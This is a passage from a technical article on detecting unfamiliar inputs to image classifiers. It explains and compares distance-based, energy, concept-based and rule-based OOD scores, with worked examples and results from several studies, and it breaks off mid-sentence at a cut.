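Here $\phi(x)$ is the input's feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. The score is the negative of the squared distance, so a higher score means a more familiar input. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to differences in directions where familiar inputs vary a lot.

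Suppose a class has its average at (0, 0), and its two features vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input at (10, 0) is one standard deviation from the average, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1. An input at (0, 5) is five standard deviations away, so its Mahalanobis distance is 5, even though it is closer to the average in straight-line distance.

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It stores the features of the training examples and finds the distance from the input to the $k$-th closest of them, $x_{(k)}$:

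$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

If the three closest training examples are at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the score for $k = 3$ is −0.5. Because the score uses the third distance rather than the first, a single odd training image cannot make an unfamiliar input look familiar.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary, removes them from the input's features, and measures the length of what remains, the residual $r(x)$. Familiar inputs should have a short residual. In the convention used here, the score is

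$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} - \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. This amounts to giving softmax the missing entry for "none of these", with $\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$ as its logit. Take logits of (2, 1, 0) and $\alpha = 0.5$. A residual of length 2 gives "none of these" a probability of 0.20, and a residual of length 10 gives it 0.93.

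### No score was best everywhere

The medical comparison by Chhetri and colleagues included three of these scores. Its known endoscopy classes were three healthy landmarks of the digestive tract, and the other five classes were OOD. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95:

| Score | Endoscopy | Retinal scans | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 63.64% / 67.90% | 83.84% / 38.08% | 93.41% / 23.74% |
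| Mahalanobis | 84.10% / 40.68% | 90.24% / 28.45% | 93.53% / 26.44% |
| ViM | 82.64% / 40.74% | 89.79% / 28.72% | 93.56% / 25.67% |

On endoscopy, the Mahalanobis score had the highest AUROC of all 13 methods, including the one that Chhetri and colleagues propose. On tissue slides, the three scores were nearly tied, and energy had the lowest FPR95 of the three.

From these results one might conclude that feature distances are simply better. But Karmacharya and colleagues compared the scores on two networks trained on ImageNet, and the order depended on the network. These are averages over eight sets of OOD images, again as AUROC and FPR95:

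| Score | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 70.8% / 90.5% | 87.1% / 40.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 89.4% / 35.2% | 74.0% / 57.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 87.4% / 37.1% | 87.2% / 34.1% |
| ViM | 89.3% / 36.0% | 89.3% / 29.3% |

Energy can fail to separate images that no person would confuse. With ResNet-50, it separated handwritten digits from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 96.8%, but with the vision transformer the AUROC was 52.7%, barely better than guessing.

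ViM's results vary widely between test sets, though its average makes it look like the safe choice here. On ResNet-50, it did much better than energy on pictures of textures (97.6% against 88.7%) but worse on SSB-Hard, a set of new classes that resemble the known ones (65.2% against 72.1%). An engineer choosing between them would need to know what sort of unfamiliar input to expect.

The ranking of these scores can also change from one research team to another. For the same type of vision transformer on ImageNet, Yang, Kim and Bahk reported an AUROC of 44.8% for the nearest-neighbour score, as mentioned earlier, and 79.3% for energy. Karmacharya and colleagues reported 87.4% for nearest-neighbour and 70.8% for energy. The teams used different collections of OOD images, and may also have used different trained weights or stored different numbers of training examples. Both papers propose a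 rival method, but that gives the researchers no obvious reason to favour one older score over another.

Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute the failures to a weakness in each type of score. The energy score misses OOD inputs that happen to produce large logits. The Mahalanobis score needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix, which is hard to get when there are many features. The nearest-neighbour score is affected by "hubness", where a few training examples in a high-dimensional space become the nearest neighbours of many points, so an OOD input can look close to the training data.

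### A distance without a reason

Better detection did not make the scores easier to interpret. A Mahalanobis distance of 5 means that an input's features are unusual, but the user can't tell from it which ones. In the two-feature example, inputs at (50, 0) and (0, 5) both have a distance of 5, although each is unusual in a different feature.

A list of how much each feature contributed to the distance would be hard to interpret for the small vision transformer that Chhetri and colleagues used for endoscopy, because its 384 features are unnamed. If the features are correlated, the formula also contains terms for pairs of features, so there is no single correct way to divide the distance among individual features.

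The nearest-neighbour score is a little more interpretable because the software can display the closest training images. These give the user an idea of what the network treats as similar to the input, but they don't explain what makes the input different.

### The Invisible Gorilla effect

A user also cannot tell from the scores which inputs a detector tends to miss. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a systematic pattern in such misses. They named it after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

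Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors would flag photographs that did contain ink or colour charts. Across all their experiments they tested 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations, and they labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the foreign object. One would expect an object to be easier to detect the less it resembles anything in the training data. For most methods the opposite was true: they detected red ink, which resembles the reddish-brown lesions, better than green, purple or black ink. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet-18 network:

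| Score | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 69.8% | 68.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| ViM | 75.3% | 74.5% |

The Mahalanobis score detects images with red ink better than softmax confidence does, but it is worse at detecting images with other ink colours. Adjusting the threshold does not remove this gap between colours. When Anthony and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of familiar images, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 24% of the images with red ink and 57% of those with other colours. For softmax confidence, both figures were about 52%. On average across the ink and colour-chart tests, AUROC fell by 7.1 points for scores based on hidden features and by 1.5 points for scores based on the network's output, among which Anthony and colleagues include ViM. They did not test the energy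 score.

The missed images matter because the classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink. Purple was also the most common colour, with 1,481 images. Only 22 images had red ink alone, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, even though Anthony and colleagues averaged over 25 trained networks.

Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts in the photographs to check whether the effect came from colour or from some other difference between images with red ink and the rest. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8%, while giving the other charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%. These changes are small, but they come from altering only the colour.

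An experiment on chest X-rays provides stronger evidence that the effect depends on the features the network has learned. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognize an enlarged heart, which appears bright. When they added small squares to the images, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 6.3 points lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. After they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the AUROC was instead 4.3 points lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest.

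Their explanation is that colour tends to vary along directions in which the features of familiar images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis formula gives less weight to differences along such directions, as it did to the difference of 10 in the earlier example, so a large change of colour may barely affect the distance. This explanation seems incomplete, because the nearest-neighbour score does not divide by the variance and had an even larger gap.

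Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several scores, but not all. Finding those directions requires examples of foreign objects in different colours, so an engineer must already suspect that colour is the problem. Varying the colours during training had inconsistent effects, and strong variation reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. The gap between colours also depends on which layer the features come from, and at some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

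When the detector does not flag a photograph with purple ink, the photograph's score is similar to that of a clean one. Anthony and colleagues found the pattern only by sorting thousands of images by hand.

### Counterfactual distance

One way to make a distance more readable is to measure it to something the user can look at. A counterfactual is a version of the input, changed as little as possible, that the classifier puts in a different class. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, use the size of that change as an OOD score:

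$$S_{\text{CF}}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{y \neq \hat{y}} \frac{\lVert \mathrm{CF}(\phi(x), y) - \phi(x) \rVert}{\lVert \phi(x) - \mu \rVert}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $\mathrm{CF}(\phi(x), y)$ is the counterfactual for another class $y$, and $\mu$ is the average of the training features. With four classes, if the counterfactuals for the other classes lie at distances 2, 3 and 4 and the input is at distance 10 from $\mu$, the score is 3/10, or 0.3.

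A small score indicates an OOD input. The idea is that familiar inputs lie well inside their class's region, while unfamiliar ones tend to lie near the boundaries. This does not always hold, since an unfamiliar image can also lie far from any boundary, which is why softmax confidence misses it.

In principle, the user could see how the input would have to change, for example that the classifier would have answered "2" if a particular stroke were missing. Searching for changed images is slow, so the version that Stoica and colleagues tested works on features instead of pixels. It builds each counterfactual from the nearest training example of the other class. The user therefore sees real training images, some from the predicted class and some from the others, in order of distance.

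In their example, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 receives an "8" and answers "3". The closest 3s in the training data look rather different from the input, which is closer to some 2s. A user can see that none of the retrieved digits match the input and conclude that it is probably something new. If the input had closely resembled the 2s, the user might have suspected an ordinary misclassification.

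This lets a user check the input against known examples, but the images do not fully explain the score. The formula averages distances to the other classes only, so it does not use the images from the predicted class. The user also compares images by eye, while the detector compares features, and two images may be close in feature space for reasons the user cannot see. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that they have only case studies so far and that user studies are still needed to assess the explanations' practical value.

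As a detector, the method averaged an AUROC of 93.5% on CIFAR-10, about the same as ViM. On a 200-class version of ImageNet it averaged 92.6%, against 90.2% for the best alternative. On CIFAR-100 it reached 97.1%, while the best of the eight older methods reached 82.9%. This margin is surprisingly large compared with the nearest-neighbour score, which also relies on distances to training examples, so it would be good for another team to reproduce the result.

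### Profiles of several measurements

Another approach is to replace the single number with many. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images like those in the training data. The method adds noise to the input at several levels $\sigma$, lets the model clean up each noisy version $x_\sigma$, and compares the two with several measures $d^{(m)}$:

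$$\phi^{(m)}_{\sigma}(x) = d^{(m)}\bigl(x_\sigma,\, D_\sigma(x_\sigma)\bigr)$$

$D_\sigma(x_\sigma)$ is the cleaned-up image. One measure compares individual pixels, while others compare local structure or texture, or estimate how similar the images would look to a person. Six measures at ten noise levels would give a profile of 60 numbers. Different shifts should produce different profiles. For example, blurring affects fine texture more than overall layout.

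The paper also proves that for almost any single score, different distributions of inputs can produce the same distribution of scores. The proof relies on different inputs sharing a score, like the points (50, 0) and (0, 5) above, because some of these inputs can become more common and others rarer without changing how often each score occurs. The same argument would apply to a profile of 60 numbers whenever different inputs share a profile, so the evidence that 60 numbers are enough has to come from experiments rather than the theorem.

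In one such experiment, a small classifier had to identify which of several OOD collections an image came from, after training on labelled examples of each. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it was right 62% of the time using the profile, 23% using energy and 19% using the Mahalanobis distance. Combining all the ordinary scores reached only 34%. But with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the combined scores did almost as well as the profile, at 70.8% against 71.3%. Much of the profile's benefit there seems to come from having several numbers rather than from the diffusion model.

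A result such as "this resembles our corrupted images" gives the user something to check and suggests what to do next. However, it requires more computation, since the diffusion model must process every image at several noise levels. The classifier that names the shift must also be trained on labelled examples of every kind it should recognize. It will label a new kind of shift as one of those it was trained on, just as a cat-dog classifier will label an airplane as a cat or a dog.

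## Explaining an existing detector with learned concepts

An engineer may want to explain a working detector's alarms without replacing the detector. Choi and colleagues proposed a method for this in a 2022 preprint, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023. To their knowledge, it was the first method to explain an OOD detector's decisions in terms a person can understand. The method learns a set of concepts, discards whatever those concepts don't capture, and measures how well the unchanged detector still works.

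### Rebuilding an activation from concepts

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, had already done something similar for classifiers. Both methods cut the classifier at one of its layers. In an image classifier, the activation there is a grid with one feature vector for each patch of the image. Choi and colleagues then proceed as follows:

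1. Take the inner product of each patch's feature vector with each of $m$ concept vectors. This gives $m$ concept scores per patch.
2. Feed the concept scores, and nothing else, to a small neural network $g$ that produces an activation of the original size.
3. Put this rebuilt activation in place of the original and run the remaining layers and the detector on it.

If $C$ is the matrix whose columns are the concept vectors, the rebuilt activation is $\hat\phi(x) = g(\phi(x)\,C)$. If each patch has 2,000 features and there are 100 concepts, multiplying by $C$ reduces the 2,000 features to 100 concept scores, and the network $g$ uses what it learned in training to estimate the original features from those scores. If the detector works as well on the rebuilt activation as on the original, the concept scores contain enough information to reproduce its performance.

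### Detection completeness

Yeh and colleagues measure how much of a classifier's accuracy, above the level of guessing, survives the rebuilding. Choi and colleagues call this classification completeness and define a similar measure for detectors:

$$\text{detection completeness} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{rebuilt}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

Here $\text{AUROC}_{\text{rebuilt}}$ is the highest AUROC that any $g$ can achieve. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on the original activations and 0.82 on the rebuilt ones, its detection completeness is 0.32/0.40, or 0.8. A value of 0 means that the detector does no better than chance on the rebuilt activations. The value can slightly exceed 1, because a detector sometimes works better on the rebuilt activations.

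The two versions can disagree on individual images even when the detection completeness is 1. The earlier detector gave three ID images the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two OOD images the scores 0.7 and 0.3. If rebuilding swaps the two OOD scores, the AUROC is still 5/6 and the completeness is 1, but a different OOD image now outscores an ID image. An explanation of why the rebuilt version accepted that image would describe a decision that the original detector did not make. Choi and colleagues address this during training by penalizing differences between the two scores for each image.

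### Concept separability

Concepts can be complete and still give a user little to look at, if accepted and flagged images have similar scores on all of them. Choi and colleagues therefore also want the two groups to have clearly different concept scores. They reduce the scores of each image to one number per concept, the largest absolute value over all patches, and compute

$$J_{\text{sep}} = (\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}})^{\top} S_w^{-1} (\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}})$$

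where $\mu_{\text{in}}$ is the average list of concept scores for the images that the detector accepts, $\mu_{\text{out}}$ is the average for those it flags, and $S_w$ records how much the scores vary within each group. As with the Mahalanobis distance, a difference counts for less if the scores vary a lot anyway.

For a single concept, the formula divides the squared difference between the two averages by the sum of squared deviations within the groups. Suppose three accepted images score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for "furry skin", and three flagged images score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The averages differ by 0.6 and the squared deviations add up to 0.04, so the separability is 0.36/0.04 = 9. If the scores for "grass" are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 for accepted images and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for flagged ones, the separability is 0.01/0.64, or about 0.02. A user who wants to know what distinguishes the flagged images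 therefore learns much more from "furry skin" than from "grass", which barely separates the two groups.

The groups are based on the detector's decisions rather than the ground truth. This is right because an explanation must also cover the detector's mistakes.

### Learning and ranking the concepts

Nobody labels the concepts in advance. The method adjusts the concept vectors and the rebuilding network together to maximize

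$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\bigl[\log \hat p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{expl}} R - \lambda_{\text{norm}} J_{\text{norm}} - \lambda_{\text{mse}} J_{\text{mse}} + \lambda_{\text{sep}} J_{\text{sep}}$$

The $\lambda$s are weights that the engineer chooses, and the terms do the following:

- $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log \hat p_y(x)]$ rewards the classifier for giving the correct class a high probability after rebuilding.
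- $R$, which comes from Yeh and colleagues, rewards each concept vector for lying close to the image patches most similar to it, and penalizes concept vectors that resemble each other. It is meant to make concepts coherent and avoid duplicates.
- $J_{\text{norm}}$ is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations of ID images.
- $J_{\text{mse}}$ is the average squared difference between the detector's scores before and after rebuilding, for both ID and OOD images.
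- $J_{\text{sep}}$ is the separability.

With only the first two terms, this is essentially the older method for explaining the classifier alone. Choi and colleagues use this two-term version as their baseline.

The paper describes the detector as a black box, meaning that the method does not depend on how the detector computes its score. But the engineer must be able to run the detector on a substituted activation. Training by gradient descent also requires a score that responds smoothly enough to changes in the activation, so a detector that returns only "accept" or "flag" would not be enough.

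To find out which concepts matter most for a given class, Choi and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. It is the average increase in completeness from adding a concept to the others:

$$\text{SHAP}_j(c_i) = \sum_{C' \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{|C'|!\,(m - |C'| - 1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[\eta_j(C' \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta_j(C')\bigr]$$

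Here $C$ is the set of concepts, and $\eta_j(C')$ is the detection completeness of the subset $C'$ for images that the classifier assigns to class $j$. Suppose there are two concepts. "Furry skin" alone gives a completeness of 0.6, "oval face" alone gives 0.3, both together give 0.8, and the empty set gives 0. "Furry skin" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.55. "Oval face" adds 0.3 or 0.2, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.8, the completeness of the whole set.

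There are far too many subsets of 100 concepts to try them all. In their version for classifiers, Yeh and colleagues estimate the values by regression.

The user sees a bar chart of the top five concepts for the predicted class. One set of bars shows the image's concept scores, and the other shows the "ID profile", the average scores of in-distribution (ID) images that the classifier assigned to that class and the detector correctly accepted. The user can then see where the image differs from the profile.

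### Fifty kinds of animal

Choi and colleagues tested the method on Inception-V3, a convolutional network, trained to recognize 50 animal classes with an accuracy of 92.13%. They explained five detectors: softmax confidence, two refinements of it called ODIN and Generalized ODIN, the energy score and the Mahalanobis score. To learn the concepts, they used 30,000 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, as examples of OOD inputs, after removing pictures that contained any of the 50 animals. They then tested on other OOD collections. These are the detection completeness scores for photographs of places:

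| Detector | Concepts learned for the classifier only | Concepts learned for classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 |

The concepts learned only for the classifier were nearly complete for it, with a classification completeness between 0.977 and 0.990. They were much less complete for the detectors, especially on texture images, where completeness fell to 0.557 for the energy detector. If that detector's original AUROC on textures were 0.90, its AUROC after rebuilding would be about 0.72. Concepts that are enough to explain a classification may therefore not explain its uncertainty.

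A rebuilt activation preserves the prediction as long as the same logit stays highest. The energy score also depends on the overall level of the logits, and when concepts are learned for the classifier alone, little in the training favors preserving that level. This may be why energy had the lowest completeness of the five scores.

However, the baseline has both different concepts and a rebuilding network that was never trained to reproduce the detector's score. Part of the gap may therefore come from that network rather than from the concepts. A fairer test would keep the classifier's concepts fixed and train a new rebuilding network for the detector.

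The separability results are more direct evidence about the concepts, because separability does not involve the rebuilding network. Choi and colleagues report it as the relative improvement over a baseline set of concepts, taking the median across classes. For softmax confidence, the figure was 0.694 for the classifier's concepts and 1.892 for concepts learned with the two rebuilding terms, $J_{\text{norm}}$ and $J_{\text{mse}}$, but without the separability term. So concepts learned to reproduce the detector also distinguished its decisions better, even though nothing in the training asked for that. (By the stated definition, the classifier's concepts should score 0 when compared with themselves, so the order of these figures is safer to rely on than their size.)

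The two rebuilding terms also account for most of the gain in completeness. They raised it from 0.774 to 0.947 for softmax confidence, and the separability term added only 0.013. For energy, the separability term lowered completeness from 0.965 to 0.943.

Explaining the detector also took more concepts. In one comparison for the energy detector, both methods started with 100 concepts. After near-duplicates were removed, the baseline had 44 left and the new method still had all 100. The baseline's top concepts for the class "collie" were vaguely dog-like, while the new method's were more specific.

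### A collie, a place and a horse

For images that the classifier labels "collie", the top concepts for the energy detector are "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". When the detector correctly accepts a photograph of a collie, the image's concept scores closely resemble the ID profile. When it correctly flags a photograph of a place that the classifier has labelled "collie", the scores look quite different. A user can check this by looking for the fur and the face in the picture.

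In another case, the detector wrongly accepted a picture from the collection of places. The picture scored as high for "furry dog skin" as a normal collie, and Choi and colleagues confirm that dog fur is visible in it. They call such errors "understandable mistakes". The picture counts as OOD because it came from that collection, so one could argue that the detector was right to accept it and that the OOD label is wrong.

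In a third case, the classifier mistook a horse for a collie. The detector flagged the image, which counts as a false alarm because horses are one of the 50 classes, but the alarm was useful because the classifier was wrong. The bars show that the image does not fit the collie profile. It doesn't fit the horse profile either, since the top concepts for horses are "round brown body" and "brown oval face of horse". Choi and colleagues suggest adding more varied horses to the training data, such as black and white ones, but they did not retrain the classifier to see whether this worked. An energy score alone would give no basis for suggesting this kind of repair.

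### Sufficient concepts need not be the ones the detector uses

Completeness shows only that the concept scores are sufficient to reproduce the detector's performance. This is weaker than the claim by Choi and colleagues that a user can verify that the detector relies on these concepts.

A concept can have a completeness of 1 even if the detector doesn't use it. Suppose a layer has two features, one for fur and one for grass, and the detector's score is the grass feature. All the ID images show furry animals on grass, with features (1, 1), and all the OOD images show neither, with features (0, 0). The method learns one concept vector, (1, 0), and people who look at its example images name it "fur". The rebuilding network copies the fur score into both features. This rebuilds every activation exactly, so the completeness is 1, and the concept separates accepted images from flagged ones perfectly.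 But because the detector uses only the grass feature, it would give a dog on a carpet, with features (1, 0), a score of 0 and flag it, while the rebuilt version would give it a score of 1 and accept it.

The rebuilding network in this example restores information that the name "fur" doesn't convey. The real network has much more capacity to do this, because it has a hidden layer of 500 units and receives every concept's score for every patch. With 100 concepts and, say, 64 patches, it receives 6,400 exact scores, while the user sees five bars.

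One reply to this objection is that the layers after the cut and the detector itself stay fixed, so the rebuilding network cannot simply learn its own detector and has to produce activations that the original detector scores in the same way. Yeh and colleagues give this as a reason for rebuilding the activation rather than predicting the output directly. The image-by-image penalties also rule out many false matches, though not the one in the example, where activations and scores match exactly on all the data.

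Recent theory supports part of the approach. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) proves that if the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, a classifier's outputs must be close too, provided its remaining layers cannot amplify small changes without limit. The same reasoning should apply to a detector's score under the same condition. But the guarantee covers only the distribution used to measure the rebuilding error. $J_{\text{norm}}$ averages over ID images, so it does not provide such a guarantee for the OOD images a detector is meant to catch.

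Kůr and colleagues also point out that contributions computed through the rebuilt activation describe the rebuilt model, which may differ from the original. They say that the meaning of the concepts needs a separate evaluation. For example, if we used one concept vector for each raw feature, the concept scores would be the activation itself, so completeness would be 1 even though nothing had been explained.

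Low completeness is more informative than high completeness. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) explains that if the concepts cannot reproduce a classifier's output, the model is probably using information that they don't capture. A low score is therefore evidence against an explanation, unless the rebuilding network is at fault, but a high score does not confirm the explanation.

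The Shapley ranking has the same limitation, because it divides completeness among the concepts rather than measuring their influence on the output. Yeh and colleagues showed that completeness and influence can differ when they explained a classifier of positive and negative film reviews with four concepts. One covered hostile phrases such as "wasting my time", and another covered milder negativity. The milder concept had the higher Shapley value, 0.306 against 0.280. But when they appended typical phrases from these two concepts to every test review, the hostile ones lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, and the milder ones only to 0.364. They suggest that the milder concept contributes more to completeness because it helps with weakly negative reviews that the hostile one misses. Finding out which concepts drive a detector's score would likewise require changing them and observing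 the effect.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) reports that participants preferred explanations with fewer than 32 concepts, so a chart of five bars is a sensible choice. But the energy detector's completeness of 0.943 applies to the full set of concepts, and the five shown may be much less complete. The bars also don't show how much each departure from the profile lowered this image's score.

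### Where the names come from

The algorithm only numbers its concepts. People then give them names, such as "furry dog skin", by looking at the image patches closest to each concept vector. Yeh and colleagues tested this step with artificial images in which five of 15 shapes determined the labels. Twenty graduate students took part, with eight testing each method. For each concept, they looked at ten example patches and chose the shape the patches had in common. With Yeh and colleagues' method, the students identified all five relevant shapes. With an older method, ACE, they identified only three, although they agreed with each other on an average of 4.6 of the five answers. People can therefore agree on what a concept shows even when it has nothing to do with the labels. Concepts in real photographs are also harder to name than shapes chosen from a list.

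Concepts that separate accepted images from flagged ones more sharply can be harder to name. As Choi and colleagues increased the weight on separability, the concepts became less coherent, and fewer patches came close enough to a concept vector to serve as examples. At the highest weight, they say, users could hardly understand what the concepts stood for.

The method also needs OOD images for training, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to obtain. They tried replacing COCO with altered versions of the animal photographs, and the detection completeness for energy on photographs of places barely changed, from 0.943 to 0.940. So an engineer may not need a separate collection of OOD images, at least for ordinary photographs.

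A similar completeness score doesn't guarantee similar explanations, though. Ramaswamy explained the same model with the same method but different sets of example images. With one set, the explanation of the class "arena/hockey" used the concepts "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "skate-board", while with another it used "plaything" and "road". Choi and colleagues leave open how the choice of OOD images affects the explanations themselves. If changing those images removed "furry dog skin" from the top of the collie ranking, the user would get a different explanation for the same alarm, even though the detector had not changed.

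## Scores built from concepts named in advance

An algorithm found the collie concepts before people named them, and some of the names may be wrong. An engineer can avoid having to name concepts afterwards by writing them down first and computing the score from them. The meaning of a concept such as "four wheels" is then clear, but someone still has to check that the software responds to wheels.

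### Ranking concepts for an image

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) builds such a score on CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into vectors in a shared space, where the vectors for a picture and a phrase that fits it should point in similar directions. An ordinary CLIP classifier compares the picture with the name of each class, while the paper's method, ORCA, compares it with $K$ concepts for each class, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel.

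1. Compute the similarity between the image and every concept of every class.
2. Sort the concepts by similarity and keep the top $K$.
3. Predict the class that has the most concepts among these $K$. The confidence is its share of them.

If the model clearly recognizes a camel, camel concepts should fill the top places. A mixture of concepts from several classes suggests an error. A weighted version of ORCA also takes the order into account:

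$$\text{confidence} = \max_c \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,[a_i \in A_c], \qquad w_i = \frac{\log(K-i+2)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log(K-j+2)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the concept in place $i$, $A_c$ is the list of concepts for class $c$, and the bracket is 1 if the concept is on the list and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each class has four concepts, and the top four for a picture are "humps on back", "shaggy coat", "flowing mane" and "long eyelashes". "Flowing mane" belongs to the horse and the other three to the camel, so the unweighted confidence is 0.75. With weights of 0.34, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.14, the weighted confidence is 0.77. If "flowing mane" had come first, the weighted confidence would be 0.66, while the unweighted one would still be 0.75.

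For datasets with few classes, Nguyen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3.5 for distinctive visual concepts and chose ten per class by hand. For larger datasets, they took candidate concepts from an existing collection and kept those most similar to each class's images.

### Better at catching errors

ORCA mainly detects misclassifications. Every test image belonged to one of the listed classes, and the score had to separate right answers from wrong ones. FPR95 is therefore the share of wrong answers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the right ones. These results use a vision transformer and the weighted version of ORCA. EuroSAT and RESISC45 are collections of satellite and aerial images.

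| Images | Softmax AUROC | Softmax FPR95 | ORCA AUROC | ORCA FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 58.7% | 89.0% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 71.1% | 83.4% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 79.4% | 72.9% | 80.9% | 71.7% |
| EuroSAT | 76.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| RESISC45 | 77.9% | 80.4% | 78.2% | 76.5% |

The gains are mostly in FPR95, and even there the detector accepts more than half of the errors. With a convolutional network, ORCA's AUROC was slightly below that of softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but 7 points higher on EuroSAT. The unweighted version had the lowest FPR95 on ImageNet, at 69.2%, but did worse than softmax confidence on RESISC45 with both networks.

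The two scores are also evaluated on different sets of predictions, because ORCA changes the classifier's answers. On ImageNet, it raised the vision transformer's accuracy from 58.4% to 63.2%. Much of the benefit there seems to come from using descriptions at all, since averaging the similarities of each class's concepts and applying softmax gave an AUROC of 80.8% and an FPR95 of 71.3%, about the same as ranking them.

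Nguyen and colleagues describe the satellite images as out-of-distribution for CLIP, but they did not test images of classes missing from the list. ORCA's confidence may be unreliable on such images because, like softmax confidence, it stays the same if every similarity falls by the same amount. If a camel-horse classifier is shown a picture of an airplane, four concepts will still rank highest, and all four might belong to the camel.

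When ORCA does catch an error, the user can read the top concepts. In one example, an ordinary CLIP classifier confidently labels a ship "automobile". ORCA's top concepts include both automobile concepts ("road vehicle" and "four wheels") and truck concepts ("cargo area" and "trailer"), so its confidence is much lower. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the error to a road in the picture. In another example, a distant sailboat gets concepts for airplanes and birds, which they attribute to its shape and the sky-like water. The concepts show which classes the model confused, but the researchers inferred the causes by looking at the pictures. Confirming the road's effect would require testing the picture with the road edited out.

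### The attribute or the class

A high score for "humps on back" might mean that CLIP responded to humps, or only that the picture resembles a camel. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, tested this on descriptions written by a language model. A small version of CLIP classified 59.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly when each text included the class name, as in "strawberry, which is red", but only 15.5% when the text contained the description alone. They also cite an experiment in which random words worked as well as the descriptions, as long as the class name was included.

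Attributes are of some use on their own. When Gare and colleagues chose attributes by their fit to the images of each class, five per class gave 23.8% accuracy, and a full weighted pool gave 45.5%. ORCA reached 62% to 63% with the two CLIP image networks tested. This would be surprisingly high for descriptions without class names, so its texts may well have included them, as they do in the method by Menon and Vondrick that ORCA extends. If so, the bar labelled "humps on back" partly measures similarity to the word "camel".

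A description can also be true of a class in general but false of the images being classified. Strawberries are red, but the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch are colourless line drawings, so the concept "red" counts against the right answer and might lower the confidence in it.

CLIP can also attach an attribute to the wrong object. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed it a lemon beside an eggplant, and it matched the lemon with purple. Across such pairs, CLIP chose the other object's colour about 80% of the time, although it was almost perfect when the image showed only one object. The same happened with parts, such as a car's wheels and a cat's tail. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces the problem to the comparison between image and text, which does not properly use the image vector's information about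 which attribute belongs to which object. ORCA relies on this comparison, so it could attribute the humps of a camel in the background to a horse in the foreground.

### Rules that a prediction can break

Instead of ranking concepts, one can check whether they are consistent. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, do this with German traffic signs. One network predicts the type of sign, another its colour and a third its shape. A logic program then compares the three answers with rules taken from traffic regulations, such as

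$$\text{stop sign} \;\rightarrow\; \text{red} \wedge \text{octagon}$$

which means that anything labelled a stop sign must be a red octagon. There are 1,720 possible combinations of type, colour and shape, and the rules allow only 43 of them, one for each type of sign. In the convention used here, the score is

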